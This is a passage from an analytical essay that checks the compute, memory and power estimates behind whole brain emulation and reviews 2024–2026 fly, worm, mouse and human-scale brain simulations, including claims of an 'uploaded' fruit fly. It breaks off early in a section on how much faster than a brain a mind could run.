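The roadmap divides brain models into eleven levels, adapted from a list by the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 5 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before. The FLOPS figures are for emulating a human brain at normal speed, and the two dates come from a faster and a slower forecast of computer prices.

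| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | FLOPS | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in early AI programs | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's impulses and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
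| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of the complexes inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 |
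| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown | unknown |

At level 4, the model treats each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires. At level 5, it divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, which are short lengths of fibre with nearly uniform voltage. Level 5 also needs shorter time steps, because an ion channel can open in a tenth of a millisecond.

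The entries for these two levels do not quite follow from the roadmap's own assumptions. Level 4 has 10^15 synapses, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 steps a second:

10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19

That is ten times the published figure for level 4. Level 5 has 10^15 compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per millisecond, so the total is 10^21 operations per second, a tenth of the published figure. Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have counted the 1,000 operations every tenth of a millisecond instead. With both changes, level 5 needs a hundred times as much computation as level 4, rather than ten thousand times. They called their figures debatable order-of-magnitude estimates.

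The table's computing estimates for the chemical levels may be too high in one respect and too low in another. The level 6 estimate assumes that every concentration is updated 10,000 times a second, although many chemicals in a cell change over seconds or hours. If only 1 per cent of them needed such frequent updates and the rest needed one a second, the chemistry would take about 10^23 FLOPS instead of 10^25. The level 8 estimate, however, includes only ten states for each protein. A protein with ten sites, each with or without a phosphate group, has 1,024 possible states, and cells use such changes to store and pass on signals.

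Other omissions matter less for computing. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may help process information. Emulating them would multiply the memory needed by ten or more, but computing would grow much less because their calcium signals take seconds. Electric fields may also let neurons affect their neighbours without a synapse. Tracking the fields in cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide would take about ten terabytes, roughly a thousandth of the memory needed at level 5.

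An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that a full account of ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses would probably require level 6 or a more detailed level.

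The poll is weak evidence. It had few participants, and they were probably more hopeful than neuroscientists in general because they had come to a meeting about emulation. Their consensus also spans a ten-millionfold range in computing power, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the necessary level of detail a central unresolved question. To answer it, they recommend studying animals with brains small enough for researchers to measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual.

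### The forecasts and the computers of 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom based the dates on past prices. The computing power that a dollar bought had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. They concluded that if level 5 is enough, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The faster trend gives a date of 2033, and the slower one gives 2068, or about 2049 for a project that can spend $1 billion.

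The dates are meant to be for a $1 million computer, but those in the faster forecast fit a machine that costs about $100 million. By the roadmap's own formula, 10^18 FLOPS would cost $100 million in 2019 and wouldn't fall to $1 million until 2026.

Computing prices in 2020 were between those the two trends predicted. Carlsmith puts the price of a V100, a graphics processor that does about 10^14 FLOPS, at about $10,000. That is 10^10 FLOPS per dollar, a little over half of what the faster trend predicted. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10^17 FLOPS for about $1 billion, or 4 × 10^8 per dollar, slightly better than the slower trend predicted. The V100 figure is somewhat high because the price leaves out the rest of the computer and the speed is for low-precision arithmetic. The Fugaku figure is somewhat low because the price includes years of development.

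In 2022 Frontier, in the United States, became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 FLOPS on the standard test, three years later than the faster forecast. It cost about $600 million. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have hundreds of thousands of processors and can do very roughly 10^21 low-precision operations a second, which is a tenth of the published figure for level 5 and equal to the recalculated one. But they cost tens of billions of dollars, and low precision may not be good enough for the equations that describe a nerve impulse, in which some quantities change suddenly.

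Arithmetic is also no longer the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues report that computer clusters have run simplified simulations close to the size of a human brain, and that memory and the links between processors now limit such work more than processing speed does. In a rough calculation, the 8,000 terabytes of a level 4 model would fill the memory of 40,000 processors that hold 200 gigabytes each. At 10^15 operations a second each, those processors could do 40 times the arithmetic that the table requires. But at eight terabytes a second, each processor would take 25 milliseconds to read all of its memory once, and the model has to advance a step every millisecond. To keep up with a real brain, the program would have to skip the synapses that have received no impulse since the last step.

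The roadmap foresaw this problem. It noted that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time taken to access data was falling tenfold only every 19 years. It suggested using many small processors, each with its own memory, much as Drexler had done in 1986.

Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. The computing power needed for level 4 arrived roughly on schedule, but no human emulation followed, because researchers still lack the scan and the rules for turning it into a model. Sandberg and Bostrom had considered that computers might get ahead of neuroscience. In that case, they wrote, a breakthrough in scanning or modelling could let researchers move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans, leaving society little time to prepare.

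### Power for a mechanical brain

Drexler's estimate for *Nanosystems* was 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Suppose that each floating-point operation takes one instruction, which is generous to the machine. The power needed is then the number of FLOPS divided by 10^16. At level 4, in real time, that comes to

10^18 / 10^16 = 100 watts

This is five times what a brain uses. At a fixed energy per operation, a millionfold speedup takes a million times as much.

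| Model | FLOPS in real time | Power in real time | Power at a millionfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, published figure | 10^18 | 100 watts | 100 megawatts |
| Level 4, recalculated | 10^19 | 1 kilowatt | 1 gigawatt |
| Level 5, published figure | 10^22 | 1 megawatt | 1 terawatt |
| Level 5, recalculated | 10^21 | 100 kilowatts | 100 gigawatts |

A hundred megawatts is about seven times the 15 megawatts of Drexler's sapphire block, so his 1986 estimate holds up fairly well if a brain model needs no more than level 4. At the cooling rate he later calculated, the processors would fill about a litre.

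A terawatt is more than a quarter of the world's electricity generation. The computer would fill ten cubic metres, and at Drexler's rate it would need about 8,300 cubic metres of coolant a second, roughly half the flow of the Mississippi. Such a computer breaks no law of physics, but it is a very different proposal from a machine the size of a coffee mug.

Drexler's mechanical processors would also be too slow to run a level 5 emulation a million times faster than real time. Each time step of the model would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, but the processors need a full nanosecond for one instruction. They could run the model in real time, or perhaps a few hundred times faster if the work could be divided well among them.

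The Frontier supercomputer does about 5 × 10^10 FLOPS per watt. At that rate, running a level 4 model in real time would take 20 megawatts, and a level 5 model would take 200 gigawatts by the published figure. Drexler's computer would be 200,000 times as efficient, which would cut level 5 to 1 megawatt, low enough for an ordinary office building. But level 10 follows every molecule, and even on Drexler's computer, running one brain at that level in real time would take 10^27 watts, more than twice the output of the Sun.

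### Whether the brain computes with molecules

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubted that Drexler's mechanical parts would work, also doubts that anything simpler than a molecular model can emulate a brain. His argument, in *Your mind will not be uploaded* on his blog Soft Machines, begins with the processor in a mobile phone. No two chips have the same arrangement of atoms, but engineers can predict exactly what each will compute. They designed the transistors to switch sharply at a threshold, so small physical differences do not affect the logic. An emulator of the chip can therefore ignore everything below the level of bits.

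Nobody designed the brain, and Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a clean level of this sort. When a brain learns, the information it processes changes its physical structure. An equation for a synapse contains quantities that differ between synapses and change with use. Someone who doesn't know what the molecules are doing has to measure every one of these quantities.

He then argues that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. Many proteins change shape when a particular chemical binds to them or when the voltage around them changes. In 1995 the biologist Dennis Bray pointed out that such a protein can act as a logic gate. For example, if a protein speeds up a reaction only when chemicals A and B are both attached, the reaction's product indicates that both are present, and can serve as an input to another protein. An amoeba has no neurons, but it finds food using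 circuits of such proteins. Neurons evolved from cells that already worked this way, and they still use shape-changing proteins to fire, release transmitters and form memories. Jones concludes that a true simulation has to work at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable computer could manage.

Evolution has still produced some fairly clean separations between levels without an engineer to design them. A nerve impulse either happens or doesn't, and the fibre renews it as it travels, so a weak disturbance at one end does not blur the message at the other. Chip designers use the same kind of threshold. Carlsmith notes that in some recent experiments an impulse's effects depended on more than whether it occurred, so the separation is useful but imperfect.

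Hanson made a more general reply in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that brain scientists find familiar design principles in brains even though evolution designed them, and that he would rather trust the experts in each field than Jones's general scepticism. Jones complained that this was an argument from authority, and the argument is weaker because the experts disagree. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 and found that some start with simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with all the biological detail and ask for evidence that leaving any out is safe. Because there is so little evidence, their starting point largely decides how much detail they think an emulation needs.

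If brains save energy by exploiting the particular material they are made of, that may also count against scale separation. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* argues that keeping the levels of a computer apart takes energy, and that chips whose hardware matches their software can be 10,000 times more efficient than general-purpose ones. Natural selection would not have favored spending that energy. New brain mechanisms use whatever was already there, which leaves the levels tangled together.

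This is a good reason to expect the brain to be messy, but it does not show how much of the mess affects behaviour. Even with a 10,000-fold energy penalty, a computer as efficient as Drexler's would use less energy than today's machines.

The claim that molecules compute also implies that an emulation would need much less computing power than it first appears. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued in 2002 that the brain might have as many computing elements as protein molecules. He allowed for up to 10^17 proteins and arrived at 10^23 FLOPS. His protein count is probably too low, since it gives each neuron only a million and a typical animal cell has billions. Multiplying by 10,000 to correct for this gives 10^27 FLOPS, the same as level 8.

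Level 10 takes 10^16 times more computing power than that. Its model follows the position and speed of every molecule, including the water, in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond. If a protein is a logic gate, a model has to include whether the gate is open, but not how each part of it is vibrating. Jones's argument therefore supports something like level 8, which would use about 100 gigawatts to run in real time on Drexler's computer. That is far beyond present technology, but far less power than a star puts out.

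### Noise and the softer standard

Molecules in a warm cell jostle constantly, and the brain has to work despite this. Suppose a synapse has 100 receptors, each with an even chance of being open. On average 50 are open, but the number typically varies by about five from one moment to the next. A model can draw a number from that range at random instead of calculating which receptors the surrounding water has knocked open, because the brain cannot depend on which ones are open either.

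Jones agrees that a simulation would have to include randomness, and that programmers could supply it with a random-number generator. He suggests, very tentatively, that the brain's randomness comes from quantum fluctuations, which might make its behaviour unpredictable in a way no computer can reproduce. A reader replied that, even if this is true, it would show that an emulation needs a certain kind of hardware, not that emulation is impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom had already mentioned the option of connecting the computer to a device that generates random numbers from quantum events.

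The disagreement is partly about what an emulation has to do. Jones requires a simulation to predict accurately what the person will do. A perfect physical copy of a brain would fail that test, because random events in the two brains would soon lead them to different thoughts. It would pass Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, which tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise. The errors must also not all push in the same direction. A model that makes every synapse 1 per cent too strong could go wrong even if each synapse naturally varies by 10 per cent, because a shared error doesn't cancel out the way random variations tend to.

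Brains also survive disturbances much larger than the jostling of molecules. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped. The brain replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks, but memories can last for decades. Memories therefore cannot depend on particular molecules. They may still depend on the number and state of those molecules, which cells can maintain by replacing each molecule with a similar one.

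An important part of the objection still holds. The number of receptors at a synapse carries information, so a model that gets it wrong may lose a memory. Experiments on fitting models to neurons show how this could happen. Many combinations of ion channels produce the same firing, but changing one quantity without adjusting the others can ruin the match, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12 but 3 × 6 does not. An emulation may be able to summarise the molecules' effect in a few numbers for each synapse, but the scan still has to provide the right ones.

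So the molecular objection is more serious for scanning than for computing. Jones is certain that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but he is only sceptical about whether it could ever happen.

### Matching a brain's performance

Writers often cite a much lower figure for the computing power of the brain, 10^15 FLOPS, which is a thousandth of the published figure for level 4 and a ten-millionth of that for level 5. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21.

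Carlsmith was answering a different question, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI might match people at tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving mathematics competition problems. A program can do these tasks without resembling anybody's brain. His estimate assumes that someone has written or trained the right software, which he warned might be very hard, and that the computer has enough memory and fast enough links to keep its processors busy.

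He used several methods. In one, he estimated how much computing it would take to reproduce the brain's signalling and learning in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks, and got a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. In another, he scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Moravec had also scaled up from the retina, and arrived at 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

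A third method starts from the Landauer limit, which allows a 20-watt brain to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more operations than such a limit suggests. But the limit does not cap the operations an emulation needs. A splash of water performs no useful computation, yet a computer needs an enormous number of operations to reproduce it drop by drop. Similarly, a chemical model of a neuron may use most of its operations to reproduce physics that the neuron does not have to compute. This is how level 6 can require 10^25 FLOPS, more than the number of bits the brain could erase in a second.

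The two kinds of estimate imply very different power requirements for a fast mind. At the efficiency of Drexler's computer, a machine that matched the brain's abilities with 10^15 FLOPS would use a tenth of a watt in real time and 100 kilowatts at a millionfold speedup. A level 5 emulation at that speed would use ten million times as much. Using the lower figure for a copy of a particular person assumes that almost everything the roadmap included in the model is unnecessary, and Carlsmith's estimate is not evidence for that.

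## Fly brains in software as a test of the proposals

Drexler thought that a copied brain would behave correctly if engineers made and joined all its parts correctly. Modellers can now try this with small animals by taking the complete wiring diagrams of the nematode worm and the fruit fly and adding assumed rules for how each neuron works. The successes and failures of these models give some idea of how much the wiring contributes and what else an emulation would need.

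### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of a female fly, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a running model of about 127,400 of those neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Incoming impulses push its voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. With v for the voltage, V for its resting value and g for the input from other neurons, the equations are

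dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / 20 ms, dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

An impulse from another neuron changes g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, raising it if the sender is excitatory and lowering it if the sender is inhibitory. Because g fades before the voltage fully responds, an impulse through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. To fire, a resting neuron therefore needs impulses through about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment, or through fewer if the impulses are repeated.

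The synapse counts come from the map. Software infers from the images which transmitter each neuron uses, and so whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Most of the other values come from earlier recordings and models. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275-millivolt value. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Shiu's team chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses a second brought a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

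MN9 fired in every run at that rate with the correct wiring, but in one run out of 100 with the connection strengths shuffled at random. Shiu and colleagues then stimulated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with living flies, in which they could switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

Their largest comparison covered 106 types of neuron in the part of the brain that controls feeding. The model predicted that stimulating 11 of the types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. Four of the other 95 also did, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But few types have this effect, so predicting that none would have it would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The more impressive result is that the model found ten of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues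 could test, 91 per cent were right. Without the large comparison, the figure was 84 per cent.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that the Ir94e taste neurons, which biologists had suggested attract flies to weak salt, would discourage feeding but could not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same relay neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses, so both would be expected to excite it. The model predicted that only the first group would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel most of the second group's effect.

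The model's mistakes are just as useful. Stimulating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which normally holds feeding back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed the importance of another type, Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene in Usnea that flies need for making neuropeptides (small signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse), the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. A wiring diagram does not show such signals. *Connectomes*, an article on the uses of these maps, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

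The wiring, together with a guess about which neurons excite and which inhibit, predicts a good deal about short routes from sensation to movement. The tests covered the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already knew well, and most measured only whether a neuron had an effect.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had connected this model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself, then walks on and eats.

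Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a technical account two days later. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory events to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons and uses it to steer the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain.

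| Behaviour | From the brain model | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A neuron that sets forward speed | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Steering | Two types of turning neuron | A rule, chosen by hand, for how sharply to turn |
| Cleaning the antennae | The route from touch neurons to command neurons | Virtual dust and the leg movements |
| Feeding | The route from taste neurons to MN9 | The link from MN9 to the proboscis |
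| Vision | Very little effect on behaviour | A separate, trained model of the visual system |
| Escape | A response in the brain model | Not yet connected to the body |

Eon could not have taken the leg movements from its map, because the map covers only the brain and a fly's leg circuits are in its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting the fly's path, but an emulation of the whole fly would also have to simulate the circuits that produce the leg movements.

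The 91 per cent figure is the 2024 success rate of a brain model with no body at predicting which neurons respond to a stimulus or affect a movement. Eon's account gives no comparable figure for the embodied fly's behaviour. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the brain model's accuracy as 95 per cent. That matches the result of the comparison of 106 neuron types, in which always answering "no" would score 87 per cent.

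The connections in Eon's model never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. The model also largely lacks hunger, arousal and hormones, so a simulated fly that has just eaten would react to sugar the same way as a starving one. Eon Systems wrote that its results did not yet prove that structure alone could reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon's announcement by publishing *The digital sphinx*, which describes a deliberately absurd model she had been working on since December. She and her colleagues connected the wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*,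 the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. A reviewer of the sphinx paper called Eon's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The sphinx has weaknesses too. The reviewer who objected to "uploading" pointed out that Brunton's group had not tried a random network in place of the worm's. Another noted that worms also crawl rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The sphinx also doesn't undermine the 2024 predictions, which involved no trained translator and depended on the real connection strengths. But it does show that a video of walking is poor evidence about the fly's brain when a trained controller moves the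 legs.

An "upload" in the usual sense would also preserve something of the individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left. To find out whether a model preserves such a habit, researchers would have to record a fly's behaviour before mapping its brain.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

Two newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a female fly and suggests that a fly's motor neurons are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part of the body. These local loops run largely outside the brain, so a model of the brain alone leaves them out. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the other map, of a male, in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their 2025 preprint, *Sexual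 dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, sorts the neurons into 11,691 types.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 neuron rule to the female map without changing any of the rule's parameters. They first tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies biologists already knew, and seven passed. A pathway generally passed if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input.

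One of the failures was the fly's emergency take-off. The neuron that triggers it makes only 13 ordinary synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, half a per cent of that neuron's input. In a real fly, gap junctions also pass current directly between the two cells, but the map does not record gap junctions. The pathway worked when the researchers added a connection by hand equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side. Several other pathways needed background activity. For example, one steering neuron in a walking fly shortens the strides on its own side, and the model cannot reproduce this while the leg neurons are silent.

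They then put the model into the NeuroMechFly body and released 20 simulated flies into nine arenas with obstacles and sources of odour. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. Flies whose connections were rewired at random, with each neuron keeping the number and signs of its connections, reached 18 per cent. A random walk at the same speed reached 7 per cent.

This is better evidence than Eon's video, because nothing in the model was trained and the rewired flies faced the same test. But Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule themselves. It multiplies the difference in odour between the fly's left and right by a single number from the brain model, which represents how strongly the fly wants to approach. In a simpler arena, they removed the mushroom body, the region that produces this number, and the flies reached none of the three sources. When they then fixed the number at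 1.44, close to its usual value, every fly reached all three, so the wiring's main contribution to this task is to keep that number positive.

The model could also learn to avoid an odour, after a correction. The researchers let certain synapses weaken when the odour coincided with a punishment signal. All 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, because two-thirds of the cells that should respond to particular odours were firing all the time. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of these cells respond to any one odour. The researchers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value before the flies learned only when odour and punishment were paired. In living flies, the neurons that form these synapses excite their targets largely through gap junctions,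 so the map's synapse counts are a poor guide to their effect.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, used the male map to study the legs. They modelled 10,173 neurons from the nerve cord, stimulated the two that start forward walking and measured how well opposing muscles alternated. Many randomly rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real one, so a rhythm is not evidence of correct wiring. But the real wiring coordinated the muscles better. On a scale where perfect alternation scores 1, it scored 0.31 and the best of 40 rewired networks scored about 0.15. In a separate map of another male's nerve cord, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best rewired version scored 0.08.

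Guan and colleagues also found the reason, which is that in the real wiring, a neuron that excites one muscle usually inhibits the opposing one through an intermediate neuron. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described this arrangement more than a century ago. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the two muscles tended to contract together, but swapping inputs within a single muscle group left most of the coordination intact. Only nine of the 20 pairs of muscles contributed to the higher score, and the model had no body, so nobody knows whether a fly could walk this way.

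Trained models make such questions harder to answer. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller whose layout copies the fly's wiring. Training adjusts its other parameters until the body moves well. Guan and colleagues cite work in which the apparent advantages of real wiring in trained networks largely disappeared when researchers compared those networks with suitably matched random ones.

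### Why the worm is harder

Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years, but models of the worm have been less successful than models of the fly.

The old map is part of the problem. Its makers combined data from several animals, and later work found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can differ between worms. The map also showed which neurons connect but not whether each connection excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons seem to vary their signals gradually instead of firing impulses. A fly modeller can assume that every neuron fires at the same threshold and still predict a good deal, but a worm modeller needs to know how each neuron turns input into output. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scientists have recorded only a small fraction of the ion channels that determine this. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to take many of the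 missing values from other species.

The worm also relies heavily on chemical signals that bypass its synapses. It makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation covered by the 2025 report included them. In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in living worms one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, so even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out some of their routes.

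The best recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical. Its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. This fitting makes the model's success weaker evidence about the wiring than a correct prediction from an unfitted model would be.

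Other modellers ignore the wiring and learn from recordings alone. Using data from 284 worms, one group could predict their neural activity about 20 steps, or about 14 seconds, ahead. If accuracy kept improving at the same rate, predicting 180 steps ahead, or roughly two minutes, would require data from about 8,400 worms.

Comparing the worm and fly models is not quite fair, because the modellers had different goals. OpenWorm set out to reproduce a whole animal, while researchers mostly used the 2024 fly model to study which neurons affect a movement. Nobody has a fly model that courts, fights and sleeps, or a worm model that does everything a worm does.

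### Mouse and human networks

Computers can already run much larger networks. In 2025, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications and their colleagues simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. Their model had about 9 million neurons, each with several compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds, a speedup factor of about 0.03.

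No one has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the modellers generated most connections from statistics about cell types and regions. The model also leaves out learning and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond.

Human-scale networks use simpler neurons. In 2024 a group led by Jianfeng Feng, of Fudan University and the University of Warwick, ran one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of activity took a minute or more. In 2005 Izhikevich's network, which had about 20 times as many synapses, took 50 days to simulate one second. In late 2025 Markus Diesmann's group in Germany showed that its software could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer.

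Feng's group based the connections between regions on brain scans of a living person, and the model reproduced some of that person's brain activity as a scanner records it. But a typical unit in such a scan is a cube two millimetres wide, which contains about half a million neurons. The scan cannot show how those neurons connect to each other, so the group had to invent the connections. The network has as many neurons as a human brain but only about 550 synapses per neuron, while the usual estimates for a human brain imply thousands. The model therefore contains almost none of the detail that might hold a person's memories.

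Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would not require a supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one in real time would take about 10^14 operations a second, which a single processor can do, and one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest processors could hold. But nobody has the measurements needed to fill that memory with the correct values for a mouse brain.

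### Data as the bottleneck

The 2025 report calls today's models "severely data-constrained". Recording has improved about a hundredfold since the 2008 roadmap, counting both the number of neurons recorded and how often they are sampled. Researchers can now record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, roughly half of those in a worm and most of a young zebrafish's brain. But these methods still miss most individual impulses, and sessions last minutes or hours. The report says it is doubtful that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future.

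Researchers need to stimulate neurons and see which others respond, not just record undisturbed brains for longer, because many different models can produce the same activity. A fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of the pairs share a synapse. If neurons that don't share a synapse have no direct effect on each other, only about two million pairs need testing. That assumption may not hold, since the worm's neurons often influence each other without synapses.

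Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn from small animals how structure determines function, and then apply what they learn to brains too large to record. Two of them, Shiu and Arkhipov, build such models and so have an interest in this plan, but the evidence from the fly still supports it. Most of the failures in the fly models came from missing biological information, such as data on gap junctions, neuropeptides and resting activity, and a faster computer would not have prevented them.

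None of these models fully meets any of the roadmap's criteria for a running emulation. The lowest criterion, for a "functional" emulation, requires activity typical of a brain. According to the 2025 report, nobody had yet built a fly model in which all the neurons were active at their natural resting levels, and the 2026 model of the female map was silent at rest.

| Model | Neurons | Roadmap criterion | What it lacks |
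|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Complete scan of the brain's wiring | Resting activity, neuropeptides, learning |
| Eon's fly | About 140,000 | The same | The nerve cord as well |
| Fly brain and cord, Minnick and colleagues | 172,433 | Complete scan of the wiring, including the cord | Resting activity, gap junctions |
| Fly leg circuits, Guan and colleagues | 10,173 | None, because it covers only part of the nervous system | A brain and a body |
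| Worm, BAAIWorm | 136 | Functional in part, for one behaviour | More than half the neurons, neuropeptides |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | None, though it runs | Measured wiring, learning |
| Human-scale network, Feng's group | 86 billion | Some brain-like activity, but no scan of the synapses | Measured wiring below the level of regions |

Even the scans are incomplete by the roadmap's standards, since they contain little information about molecules. No model comes close to a species-generic emulation, let alone an individual one.

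Neuron counts are a poor guide to progress, as the last row of the table shows. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes an alternative from a 2026 review led by the engineer Ruohan Zhang, with Feng participating. Their "measurement-defined emulation scale" ranks a model by how fine the measurements behind it are, how much of the brain they cover and whether new ones can update the model. The roadmap's eleven levels describe how much detail a model contains, and Zhang's scale also distinguishes detail that was measured from detail that was made up.

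For a human brain, the review recommends combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistics about cell types and circuits, and a scan of the whole brain. The result could be useful in medicine, for example to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment, but it would not be enough to emulate a particular person's brain. The University of Warwick researchers also define a digital twin as a model that stays connected to a living brain through new measurements. An emulation made from a preserved brain would not be a digital twin, however accurate it was, because there would be no living brain to measure.

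## Physical limits on the speed of thought

Writers who argue that a mind could run a million times faster than a brain compare the brain's parts with what physical law allows. In 1986, for example, Drexler compared nerve fibres with wires and synapses with transistors. These writers do not base their argument on simulations like the mouse-cortex simulation of 2025, which ran about thirty times slower than a real brain.

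### The three ratios

The best-known version of the argument is one paragraph in a chapter on AI that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made these comparisons, except that he left the processor's speed unstated:

| | Brain | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1,000 impulses per second in the fastest neurons | 10^9 cycles per second in an ordinary processor | 1 million |
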